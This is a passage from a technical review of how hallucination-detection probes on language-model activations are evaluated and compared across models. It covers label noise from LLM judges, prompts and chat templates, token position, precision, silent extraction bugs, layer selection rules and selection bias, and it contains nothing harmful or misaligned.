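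*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement, but with a different measure. On two public leaderboards, two models that both got a question wrong often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The errors of today's strongest models may therefore overlap more than those of three small models from 2024.

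### Model-specific and generic labels

Simhi and colleagues tested whether a probe must be trained on the model's own errors. They trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at the last token of the answer, with up to 1,000 examples per label. One classifier used the model's own HK+ errors and correct answers. The other used a generic dataset, which pairs each question with its reference answer and a plausible wrong answer written by Mistral. They then tested how well each classifier separated the probed model's HK+ errors from its correct answers.

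The generic classifier did worse on all three models, including Mistral, which had written the wrong answers. *HACK* reports the same result.

This is a good reason not to train on ready-made answers if the aim is to catch a model's own errors. It doesn't show that one model's errors can't be used to train a probe for another, because the two training sets differ in other ways too. The model wrote the answers in only one set, and the generic set also includes facts the model may not know. The model-specific classifier also had the advantage that its training and test data came from the same procedure. A fairer test would train a probe on Mistral's activations as Mistral reads Llama's HK+ errors and correct answers, and compare it with a probe trained on Mistral's own errors and correct answers.

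A probe that has to predict errors before the model answers needs labels based on that model's own errors. In a generic dataset, every question appears with both a right and a wrong answer, so the activations at the end of the question are identical for the two labels and no probe could separate them. With model-specific labels, Simhi and colleagues could predict HK+ errors at that point.

Separating all three outcomes (correct, HK+ and HK−) was harder. Accuracy was 60% to 70% under snowballing and about 50% under the other prompts. Random guessing would give 33%.

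### Class balance

Models of different accuracy also produce different numbers of right and wrong answers. Accuracy on Roy and colleagues' 500 questions ranged from 9.6% to 64.1%, which means 48 correct and 452 wrong answers for the weakest model, and about 320 correct and 180 wrong for the strongest. For a probe that has learned nothing, the standard error of the AUROC is

SE = sqrt((n1 + n2 + 1) / (12 · n1 · n2))

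where n1 and n2 are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. For these two models:

sqrt(501 / (12 · 48 · 452)) = 0.044

sqrt(501 / (12 · 320 · 180)) = 0.027

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 0.051. The scores differ by 0.088, but they would have to differ by about 0.10 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The formula for each score's standard error is exact only at an AUROC of 0.5, but the result changes little at scores like these. It also leaves out the noise from training the weaker model's probe on so few correct answers.

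The size of the rarer class matters most. Reducing the weaker model's standard error to 0.027 would take about 1,300 questions, and a model that is right 95% of the time would need about 2,400. Choosing harder questions for the stronger model would reduce the number needed, but the two models would then answer different questions. *The First Token Knows* (2026) gave the same 1,000 questions to three models to compare them question by question.

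Simhi and colleagues drew equal numbers of right and wrong answers from every model where they had enough. This makes the noise similar across models, but the models still make different errors. A small number of errors doesn't necessarily lead to a poor probe. In Fujikawa and Sato's study, an ordinary last-token probe scored 0.879 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 on Mistral-Nemo-12B and 0.934 on Llama-3.3-70B, which had by far the fewest errors to learn from.

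### Errors by the judge

Judges seem to err mostly by marking correct answers as wrong. Fujikawa and Sato compared their judge, GPT-5 mini, with human labels for 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. It marked 83 of the 980 correct answers as wrong, or 8.5%, but only 4 of the 873 wrong answers as correct. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incomplete. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found the same bias in its judge by comparing it with four human annotators.

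An error of this kind does the most harm to accurate models, because they have more correct answers to mislabel. Suppose the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's scores. If a is the share of "wrong" labels that are false and b is the share of "correct" labels that are false, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

With GPT-5 mini's error rates, 500 questions and a probe whose true AUROC is 0.80, this gives:

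| Model's accuracy | Answers labelled wrong | Of these, actually correct | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 454 | 4 (1%) | 0.78 |
| 64.1% | 206 | 27 (13%) | 0.76 |
| 95% | 65 | 40 (62%) | 0.61 |

For the most accurate model, most of the "hallucinations" would be the judge's mistakes, so a good probe would look poor. The 8.5% rate can't hold everywhere, though, because on TriviaQA the same judge marked only 7.6% of the 70B model's answers as wrong in total.

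The formula shows that labelling errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 even when they are independent of the detector's score, so *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) goes too far in stating that AUROC stays unbiased in that case. Such errors don't change the order of detectors on one model, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) makes the narrower claim that random label noise affects all methods equally. But the errors can still distort comparisons between models, because the size of the pull depends on the model's accuracy.

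The problem is worse if the judge's mistakes depend on something the detector picks up. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found that answer length affects both the detectors and the automatic labels, which changes how the detectors rank. Hedging could have the same effect. If the judge marks correct but hedged answers as wrong and the probe has learned to recognise hedging, the probe gets credit for detecting errors the model didn't make. This would inflate the probe's score more on a model that hedges a lot.

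Ilia and Aziz provide the most direct evidence that judge quality varies with the model. They had people label answers from four Llama and Qwen models, and the ranking of the automatic labelling methods changed between models and datasets. They then scored seven confidence measures, but no probes, against both human and automatic labels. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels. Even with labels from the good judges, its AUROC was 0.11 lower on average, while the fourth-best measure's was only 0.03 lower. Of the 61 papers they surveyed that used automatic labels, 14 had checked them against human labels.

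Some researchers clean the labels with a second pass. Fujikawa and Sato had their judge recheck every answer it had marked wrong, this time without the reference, and discarded any it now accepted. On the SQuAD dataset, this removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's supposed errors and 41% of Llama-3.3-70B's, based on their training counts. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but the filter removed different questions from each model's dataset.

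A better safeguard is to label about 100 answers from each model by hand. Ilia and Aziz found that this was enough to tell good judges from bad ones. For an accurate model, most of the 100 should come from answers the judge marked wrong.

### Which errors to compare

A researcher comparing probes across models can choose among three kinds of data.

| Data | Question it answers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
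| Each model's own answers | How well can a probe detect the errors this model makes? | The models miss different questions, and different numbers of them |
| Only questions that all the models get right or all get wrong | Do the probes still differ when the questions and labels are the same? | Each model's distinctive errors are missing |
| Ready-made right and wrong answers | Do the models differ in how they process identical text? | None of the models made these errors |

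Anyone who wants to deploy a probe on a particular model needs that model's own answers. Ready-made answers are balanced and easy to obtain, and they suit a probe that will be used on text from other models. But they can give misleading results about a model's own mistakes, as they did in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Restricting the comparison to shared questions discards little data if the study counts all errors together. With a knowledge overlap of about 0.82, two of the models in *HACK* would agree on roughly seven in eight TriviaQA questions. But the restriction would discard most HK+ errors. When instructed to be accurate, Llama made 842 of these errors on TriviaQA and Mistral made 765, and even at the highest overlap in *HACK* they would share only about 220. The shared set also over-represents very easy and very hard questions, so a probe could score well on it just by detecting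 obscure topics.

The best plan is probably to report results on each model's own answers, then repeat the comparison on the shared questions. If the gap between two models shrinks by more than the noise, at least part of the original gap came from differences in which questions the models got wrong.

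## Extracting the activations

Once the answers have labels, the researcher runs each question and answer through the model and saves activations to train the probe on. For a question and answer of 50 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B computes 1,600 residual-stream vectors, one per token at each of its 32 layers, and most probes use one of them. The same rule for choosing it, such as "take the last token", can pick out very different things in two models.

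### The prompt

The wording around a statement changes the direction a probe learns, even if the statement and its label stay the same. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted linear probes on two Llama and two Gemma models, all instruction-tuned, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models processed true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In one condition the statement stood alone. In another, "Is the following correct?" came before it and "Answer:" after it. The researchers then compared the weights of two probes, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

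cosine = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes from the two conditions were almost at right angles for simple facts about cities. Probes from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other.

Most of the change came from the word "Answer". When Poulis and colleagues removed it but kept the question, the direction went back to nearly that of the bare statement. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. The word probably matters because the probe uses the activation at the last token, where the model is predicting a verdict if the prompt ends in "Answer:" and another sentence if it ends in a bare statement.

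Probes could learn to separate true from false statements under every prompt, but a probe trained on bare statements failed badly at some layers when it had to score prompted ones. In the Llama models, adding an instruction mainly helped probes trained on arithmetic to work on facts about cities, while in the Gemma models it mainly helped probes trained on counting cities. A comparison of how well Llama and Gemma probes generalise would therefore depend partly on the prompt.

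Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much of a probe's score comes from the model and how much from the prompt. The probes tested for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Each probe's direction was the average activation on prompts announcing a test minus the average on prompts describing ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each description, giving 36 pairs, and put the same task text into all of them. Across ten models from four families, two directions had a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair but different tasks, and 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, when they came from different pairs.

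Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The correlation between score and model size varied by pair from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher who used a single pair could have reported that the signal grows with size or that it shrinks. Noël estimates that ranking these models reliably would take about nine pairs, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

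The effect is probably smaller for hallucination probes. In Noël's method, the wording defines the two classes, whereas a hallucination probe uses the same prompt format for both classes and its labels come from the answers. The 0.8% also comes from four models in one family, and the model's share was 13.1% in the OLMo-2 family. But Poulis and colleagues also used the same prompts for true and false statements, and the direction still changed.

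### Shared or native chat templates

Instruction-tuned models are trained to use a chat template, a format with markers that show who is speaking. Templates differ between models. For example, Gemma-2's has no place for a system message (the developer's standing instructions), so Noël had to put that text in the user's turn. Even models in the same family can differ. Unlike the smaller OLMo-2 models, OLMo-2-32B doesn't add a beginning-of-text token.

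The template also determines the last prompt token. In Llama-3's format, it is a blank line after a marker that names the assistant. In Mistral's, it is a marker that closes the user's instruction. For a pretrained-only model with a plain prompt, it might be the colon after "Answer". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) takes activations from the token just before the response, which is often one of these markers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) does much the same and notes that the position varies with the template.

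One remedy is to give every model the same plain prompt, without a chat template. *LLM DNA* (2025) argues that this is fairer when a comparison includes both chat models and models that only continue text. Its method uses the models' responses to predict which models are related, and leaving out the template raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. This is weak evidence for doing the same with probes, because the method doesn't use activations and the gain is smaller than the reported spread of about 5 points. A plain prompt also differs from the format a tuned model was tuned on, which may affect some models more than others.

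For choosing a model to deploy, the native template is clearly right, since users will meet the model that way. For measuring the effect of instruction tuning, three runs are better than two:

- the pretrained-only model with a plain prompt
- the tuned model with the same plain prompt
- the tuned model with its chat template

The difference between the first two runs shows the effect of the changed weights, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the template. For tuned models from different families, each model's native template is probably the fairer default. Testing several wordings of the instruction would show how much the ranking depends on the wording.

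### Token position

A token's activation can contain information about earlier tokens but never about later ones, which limits what a probe can find at each position.

| Position | What it can hold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Whether the model is likely to know the answer | Which answer the model gives, if it samples several |
| Last token of the exact answer | The question and the answer | Anything the model adds or corrects afterwards |
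| Last token of the first sentence | The question and the first sentence | An answer that comes later |
| Last generated token | The whole response | Nothing in principle, but later text can swamp the signal |
| Average over tokens | A little of everything | Detail, especially in long answers |

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared positions on four models and ten datasets. They let each model answer freely and then located the exact answer, the part that decides whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that is "Hartford". These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

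| Model | Last prompt token | Last generated token | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Probing at the exact answer gives the best score for every model and shrinks the gap between the best and worst models from 0.12 at the last generated token to 0.03. Someone who used only the last generated token would conclude that instruction tuning lowered Mistral's score by 0.12, but at the exact answer the tuned version scores slightly higher.

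The exact answer isn't the best position to probe for every task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the probe on the pretrained-only Mistral scored 0.88 at the last prompt token and 0.84 at the exact answer.

Locating the exact answer can introduce a bias. For open questions, Orgad and colleagues searched for the reference answer in the response, and if it wasn't there they had Mistral-7B-Instruct pick out the answer. The search therefore handled mostly correct answers, and Mistral mostly wrong ones. If the two methods tend to end the answer at different places, a probe could learn that difference. Luo and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o extract every answer, which was about 97% accurate in a manual check.

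Counting a fixed number of tokens from the start of the answer is simpler, but models phrase their answers differently. Roy and colleagues found a drop over the first four tokens of the answer, from 0.663 to 0.580 on Pythia-1.4B and from 0.630 to 0.601 on Qwen2.5-7B. By the fourth token, a model that answers in two words has finished, while one that starts with "The painter was born in" hasn't reached the answer. Part of the drop may therefore be due to phrasing rather than to when the signal is strongest.

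Activations averaged over a response also depend on its phrasing. If the exact answer takes up two tokens, it makes up a third of the average for a six-token response and 8% for a 25-token one. Two of the models that Fujikawa and Sato tested had average response lengths of six and 25 tokens.

### When one model stops and another runs on

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a case where token position accounted for the whole gap between two models. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct questions from five datasets and capped each answer at 30 tokens. They then used their own rule to select a layer and trained a small neural network on its activations. At the last generated token, the probes averaged 0.73 on Llama and 0.85 on Mistral.

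That apparently large difference between the models may partly reflect the length of their answers. Mistral usually stops after its first sentence, whereas Llama often keeps writing until it reaches the limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Mistral answered in one sentence. Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains", repeated this in a full sentence, and hit the limit while repeating it again, so its last token was the "of" in an unfinished phrase. In another case, Llama first denied that two film directors had the same nationality, then wrote that both were American and changed its answer to yes.

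Wang and colleagues therefore took the activation at the end of the first sentence instead. A simple program finds the first full stop that isn't part of an abbreviation, a decimal number or someone's initials. These are the average AUROCs over the five datasets:

| Model | Last generated token | End of first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
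| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained-only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

In unrounded figures, Mistral's lead of 0.128 became a lead of 0.007 for Llama, which is too small to mean much. The gap had been widest on SQuAD, where Llama rose from 0.64 to 0.89 and Mistral from 0.87 to 0.88. At the end of the first sentence, the two models were within 0.014 of each other on every dataset.

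The apparent effect of instruction tuning also reversed. At the last generated token, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.06 below the pretrained-only version, but at the end of the first sentence it scored 0.02 above it. The effect of size changed less, as the 1B, 3B and pretrained-only 8B models stayed in the same order with similar gaps between their scores.

Methods that use no activations improved too. Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the model is over several sampled answers. When Wang and colleagues cut those answers to their first sentence, its score rose from 0.58 to 0.76 on Llama and from 0.67 to 0.76 on Mistral. Llama's errors had evidently been harder to detect because of the surplus text, not because of its activations.

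Llama ran on in the study by Wang and colleagues, but in the TriviaQA results of Orgad and colleagues, the tuned Mistral had the poor score at the last generated token, so we can't conclude that Llama models run on and Mistral models don't. The two studies used different versions of both models, different prompts and different length limits. Wang and colleagues also list a single plain-text prompt for both models. If they used it without chat templates, that may be part of the reason Llama ran on, since a tuned model learns to end its turn within its own template.

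Cutting at the first sentence is simpler than finding the exact answer, because it needs neither a reference answer nor a second model. It suits short factual answers. It would work badly on a reasoning model, whose first sentence is usually the start of its reasoning, or on any model that restates the question before answering it. The label should also refer to the same text as the activation. If a judge reads the whole response about the two directors and the probe gets only the first sentence, the label and the activation refer to opposite answers.

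### Residual stream, attention, MLP or single heads

The choice of component seems to matter less. In preliminary tests, Orgad and colleagues found no significant difference between the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention heads, and chose the MLP output. At three token positions, Luo and colleagues saw the same overall trends with attention outputs as with MLP outputs.

The residual stream is still the safest choice for comparing models. An MLP output contains only what one block adds, which depends on the architecture. MLP blocks in Llama receive the same layer's attention output, while those in Pythia don't. Single attention heads are even harder to compare, since none of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B has an obvious counterpart in Mistral. Probing the blocks separately is easier to justify in work on knowledge conflict.

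### Numeric precision

Models usually run with 16-bit numbers, in one of two formats. Roy and colleagues used float16, which keeps about three significant digits but can't represent anything above 65,504. Noël used bfloat16, which is slightly less precise but has a far larger range. An unusually large activation can therefore become infinite in float16 but stay finite in bfloat16, so using float16 for every model may affect some models more than others.

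Precision can also change the answers. If two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Researchers should therefore generate the answers and extract the activations at the same precision.

A mismatch is easiest to miss after the probe is finished, for example if someone fits it on a 16-bit model and then attaches it to a 4-bit copy to save memory. The software gives no error because the activations have the same length, but in tests with observer models such mismatches lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

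### Failures that produce no error message

Researchers usually collect activations with a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output whenever the layer runs. The code has to find the layer by name, and the names differ between model families. In the software that Roy and colleagues used, the list of layers is gpt_neox.layers in Pythia, model.layers in Qwen and Llama, and transformer.h in GPT-2. They report that a mismatch would have returned all zeros for Pythia-6.9B without any warning. Every answer would then have received the same score, giving an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Researchers comparing several models could mistake that result for evidence that Pythia-6.9B has no hallucination signal, although the working probe scored 0.660.

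They also avoided a common setting that automatically places a model on the available hardware, because it made hooks fail silently. They wrote their own hooks for the two largest models and used a library called TransformerLens for the five smaller ones, so the extraction software changes with model size. Running one of the smaller models through both methods would show whether this matters.

One result in the same study may be an extraction error. For Pythia-410M, the best layer was the embedding layer, which comes before any attention or MLP block. Roy and colleagues say this could be an artefact. Pythia's embedding layer gives a token the same vector wherever it appears, so if every prompt ends with the same token, the activations at that token are identical for all 500 questions and no probe can score above 0.5. Unless the prompts ended in different tokens, either something went wrong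 or "layer 0" was actually the output of the first block.

A probe on Pythia's embedding layer should score exactly 0.5 when the final token is fixed, so this is a good routine test. Researchers should also check that activations have the expected length, contain no infinities, and differ between questions. Passing the last layer's activation through the rest of the model should reproduce the model's next-token probabilities.

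### What a paper should report

Small details of extraction can affect scores more than the differences a study is meant to measure. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with its description. They differed in which layers they included, whether they dropped blank and beginning-of-text tokens before averaging, whether they shortened long prompts, and how they encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single source. At one point, Windows-style line endings reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

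A paper that compares models should therefore give these details for each one:

- the exact prompt, including any system message, chat template and beginning-of-text token
- the length limit, and the share of answers that reached it
- the rule for choosing the token, and how often it failed to find one
- for averages, which tokens went into them
- the component, and whether layer 0 means the embeddings or the first block
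- the precision used to generate answers, to extract activations and to run the finished probe
- the exact model version and the extraction software

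## Choosing the layer

Most probes use only one layer, and the usual advice is to choose one from the middle. That is a reasonable first guess, but the middle of a 32-layer model could mean any layer from 10 to 22, and a layer that works well in one model can work poorly in another.

### Why the last layer is rarely the best

The model turns the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. At the end of an answer, that token is often a full stop or an end-of-turn marker, whether the answer is right or wrong, and what the later blocks add to predict it can obscure the information about correctness. Early layers are also hard to probe for correctness because attention has not yet combined the question with the answer, so they contain mostly information about individual words.

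The layer sweep in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits this account. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC peaked at 0.867 at layer 20 and fell to 0.848 by layer 26. In a similar sweep by Wang and colleagues on an image classifier, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. That makes sense if the last layer holds what the model's own task requires, since the classifier's task is nearly the same as the probe's.

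Comparing the best of 32 layers with the last one is unfair, because the highest of many scores will usually beat any single score, even if all the layers are equally good. Choosing the middle layer in advance is fairer. Lee and colleagues did this for three models and three datasets, and the middle layer averaged 0.941, against 0.918 for the last layer and 0.910 for the layer a quarter of the way up. The last layer did no better than one picked at random, which also averaged 0.918.

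The best layer still depends on the model. Lee and colleagues found it at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B but no deeper than layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in *Streaming Hallucination Detection* it was layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. Both studies place Qwen's best layer at least four layers deeper than Llama's, although Qwen has only 28 layers and Llama has 32. The studies used different data, so the difference probably comes from the models. Some models differ more. *DRIFT* (2026) reports a peak around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B but around layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, and across the seven models Roy and colleagues studied, the best layer ranged from 0% to 85% of the model's depth.

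### Index, relative depth or distance from the end

Someone who knows the best layer in one model could look for it in another at the same index, at the same relative depth, or at the same number of layers from the end. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared layers in three Qwen3 models on trivia, maths and medical questions. These are the median best layers at the last token before the answer:

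| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 | 0.83 | 11 |

The best layer is 25 in the 8B model and 53 in the 32B model. Keeping the same index in the larger model therefore picks a layer 28 layers too early. Keeping the same relative depth gives layer 44, which is nine layers too early, while keeping the same distance from the end gives layer 53. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that distance from the end is the more stable way to describe the best layer's position.

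Almost all the evidence for choosing a layer by its distance from the end comes from the 32B model. When the choice is transferred from the 8B model to the 0.6B model, relative depth gives the correct layer, 19, while distance from the end gives layer 17. Even in the 32B model, distance from the end misses by four layers at a token near the end of the answer, where the best layer was 57, only seven from the end. Relative depth misses by 13 layers there.

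The best layer also depended more on the dataset than on the size of the model. At that later token, the median best layer was 15 layers from the end for trivia questions, nine for maths and three for medical multiple-choice questions. A rule that works on average across model sizes could still fail on any one of these tasks.

Distance from the end does worse across model families. In Lee and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, the best layer is layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is 18 layers from the end, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, matching Llama's distance from the end gives layer 10, matching its relative depth gives layer 12, and matching its index gives layer 14. All three are too early, though matching the index, the crudest rule, comes closest. None is reliable enough to replace a sweep on the new model.

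The loss in score from choosing the wrong layer depends on how steeply scores fall around the best one. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds of the depth to detect errors in answers about company accounts. In a later sweep, this was the best choice for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and it scored 0.013 AUROC below the best layer on Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-8B, two-thirds of the depth is layer 24, next to the median of 25 that Mrykhin and Malykh found on very different questions.

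The choice of layer can matter much more on some datasets than on others. Wang and colleagues compared seven neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, the scores for all seven were within 0.01 of each other, but on PsiLoQA, moving one layer deeper lowered the score from 0.885 to 0.792.

The choice of layer also depends on what the probe has to do. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests probes that detect questions with missing information. When the training and test questions came from the same source, every layer above the embeddings scored between 0.885 and 0.934 in all four models. When the test questions came from a new domain, only one to four layers were within 0.02 of the best. A probe at a fixed depth may therefore fail on new data even if it works well on data like its training set.

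### Rules for choosing a layer

The obvious way to choose a layer is to train a probe at each one and keep the layer whose probe does best on held-out answers. Wang and colleagues tested whether they could choose the layer from other properties of the activations instead. For each question-answering dataset, they used 9,000 answers to train the probes, 1,000 for validation, and 7,405 to 10,000 for testing.

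One of the rules they tested, effective rank, measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions. If p_k is the share of the total spread that falls along direction k (calculated from the singular values of the matrix of activations), then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

This measure equals 1 if all the spread lies along one direction, and 100 if the spread is equal along 100 directions. The rule picks the layer with the highest value, on the theory that activations that vary along more directions are easier to separate.

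At each layer, a text's activations form a path from one token to the next, and curvature is the average angle at which that path turns. The rule is to choose the layer with the lowest curvature.

Two other rules use the gradient of the probe's validation loss with respect to the probe's weights. One picks the layer with the highest relative gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights. The other picks the layer with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how consistent the gradients are across examples.

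Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of points locally. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, for example, but its intrinsic dimension is two. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and divided the second distance by the first. If d is the intrinsic dimension, the probability that this ratio exceeds x is

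P(ratio > x) = x^(−d)

The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points when d = 1, but for only about one point in a thousand when d = 10. The estimate of d is the value that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension is often near the end of the network, where the probe does worse. Wang and colleagues think there are two peaks, an earlier one that reflects meaning and a later, often higher one that reflects the wording of the next token. Their own rule, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension, tries to find the earlier one:

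1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer.
2. List every layer where it is higher than at both neighbouring layers, from shallow to deep.
3. For each of these peaks, look at the next w layers. Discard the peak if the dimension rises at every step across them and ends up higher than the peak.
4. Take the earliest peak that remains, or the shallowest one if none does.

Suppose w is 3 and the dimensions at layers 1 to 10 are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15, 14, 12, 13 and 18. Layer 2 is a peak, but the next three values (9, 11 and 13) rise steadily and end above 10, so the rule discards it. Layer 6 is also a peak, and the next three values (14, 12 and 13) don't rise steadily, so the rule selects it. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would give layer 10 instead.

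These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, with the activation taken at the last generated token.

| Rule | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Curvature | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
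| Validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Gradient signal-to-noise | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
| First effective peak | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |

Wang and colleagues' claim that no existing rule is consistently satisfactory and that theirs outperforms them all is too strong for question answering. Their rule's average is 0.0003 higher than that of plain validation loss on Llama and 0.0074 higher on Mistral. The Llama averages are nearly equal, but validation loss does better by 0.035 on TriviaQA and the new rule does better by 0.021 on SQuAD. On Llama-3.2-1B, validation loss has the higher average, at 0.7105 against 0.7061.

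On summaries, the new rule scores higher than validation loss by 0.017 on Llama and 0.060 on Mistral, and it has the highest score on both datasets. This advantage is more convincing, but it comes from only two models, and every rule produces a weak probe on Llama.

The new rule chooses the layer without labels, although the probe still needs them. It is also faster, but it saves only about 20 seconds on Llama, because training and checking probes at all 32 layers takes about 30 seconds. The setting w has to suit the model. Wang and colleagues used 7 for most models and 3 for Llama-3.2-1B, though the exact value rarely mattered on the two larger models where they varied it. For someone who already has labelled answers, choosing the layer by validation loss is simpler and, on questions, about as good.

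The choice of rule can also change which model appears to have the better probe. With answers cut to their first sentence, Llama and Mistral nearly tied under the new rule, but Llama led by 0.069 under effective rank and Mistral led by 0.049 under the relative gradient norm. The answers and activations were the same each time, so a researcher who used a poor rule could report a large difference in favor of either model.

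### The best of 32 tries

If a researcher tries every layer and reports the highest test score, the score will be too high on average. Take 100 hallucinations and 100 correct answers, and suppose the activations contain no information about which is which. The true AUROC is then 0.5 at every layer, and the standard error, by the same formula as before, is

sqrt(201 / (12 · 100 · 100)) = 0.041

The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. If the layers were independent, the best one would therefore be expected to score

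0.5 + 2.07 · 0.041 = 0.58

A model with 64 layers gets twice as many draws, and its best layer would score about 0.60 on average. Depth therefore gives a model a small unfair advantage. The number of labelled answers matters more. With 1,000 hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers, the best of 32 layers would score 0.53 on average.

The shallower of two models can have the larger bias from picking the best layer. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, but Pythia's scores in Roy and colleagues' study are noisier because it got few questions right. If there were no signal and the layers were independent, picking the best layer would add about 0.07 to Pythia's score and 0.05 to Qwen's.

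Layers in a real model are far from independent, because each block only adds to the vector it receives. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected bias is multiplied by sqrt(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best of 32 layers in the first example would have an expected score of 0.53 instead of 0.58. This formula is only approximate, because in real models the correlation is higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones.

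*Knowing When Not to Answer* uses a Bonferroni correction to account for testing 49 layers. This divides the usual 5% significance threshold by 49, which lowers it to about 0.001. The weakest of the main results, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 cases, easily passes. This is good evidence that a signal exists, but the correction doesn't lower the reported score, which may still be too high.

Nested cross-validation does remove the bias:

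1. Divide the answers into five parts and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four parts, run cross-validation at every layer and pick the layer with the highest average AUROC.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all four parts.
4. Score it once on the part set aside.
5. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, and average the five scores.

In the example with no signal, some layer will still score highest in step 2 by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the answers set aside, so the average score is about 0.5. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, rather than how well any one layer works. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that nesting can't fix wrong labels or a split that puts related cases on both sides.

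Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the bias from choosing the best layer on a different task, in which probes had to recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. In 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, taking the best of 12 layers raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The bias was no larger in deeper models, probably because they tried 12 layers in every model. Their selection was not fully nested, since the probes used to choose the layer had partly trained on the test answers, so the true bias may be somewhat larger.

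For hallucination probes, Lee and colleagues found that nested and ordinary cross-validation scores differed by at most 0.010. Cho and colleagues also report a nested check, with differences of +0.005 and −0.026 on two models. But they describe searching over the number of dimensions, and their ordinary score used a fixed number of dimensions, so we can learn little from this check about choosing a layer.

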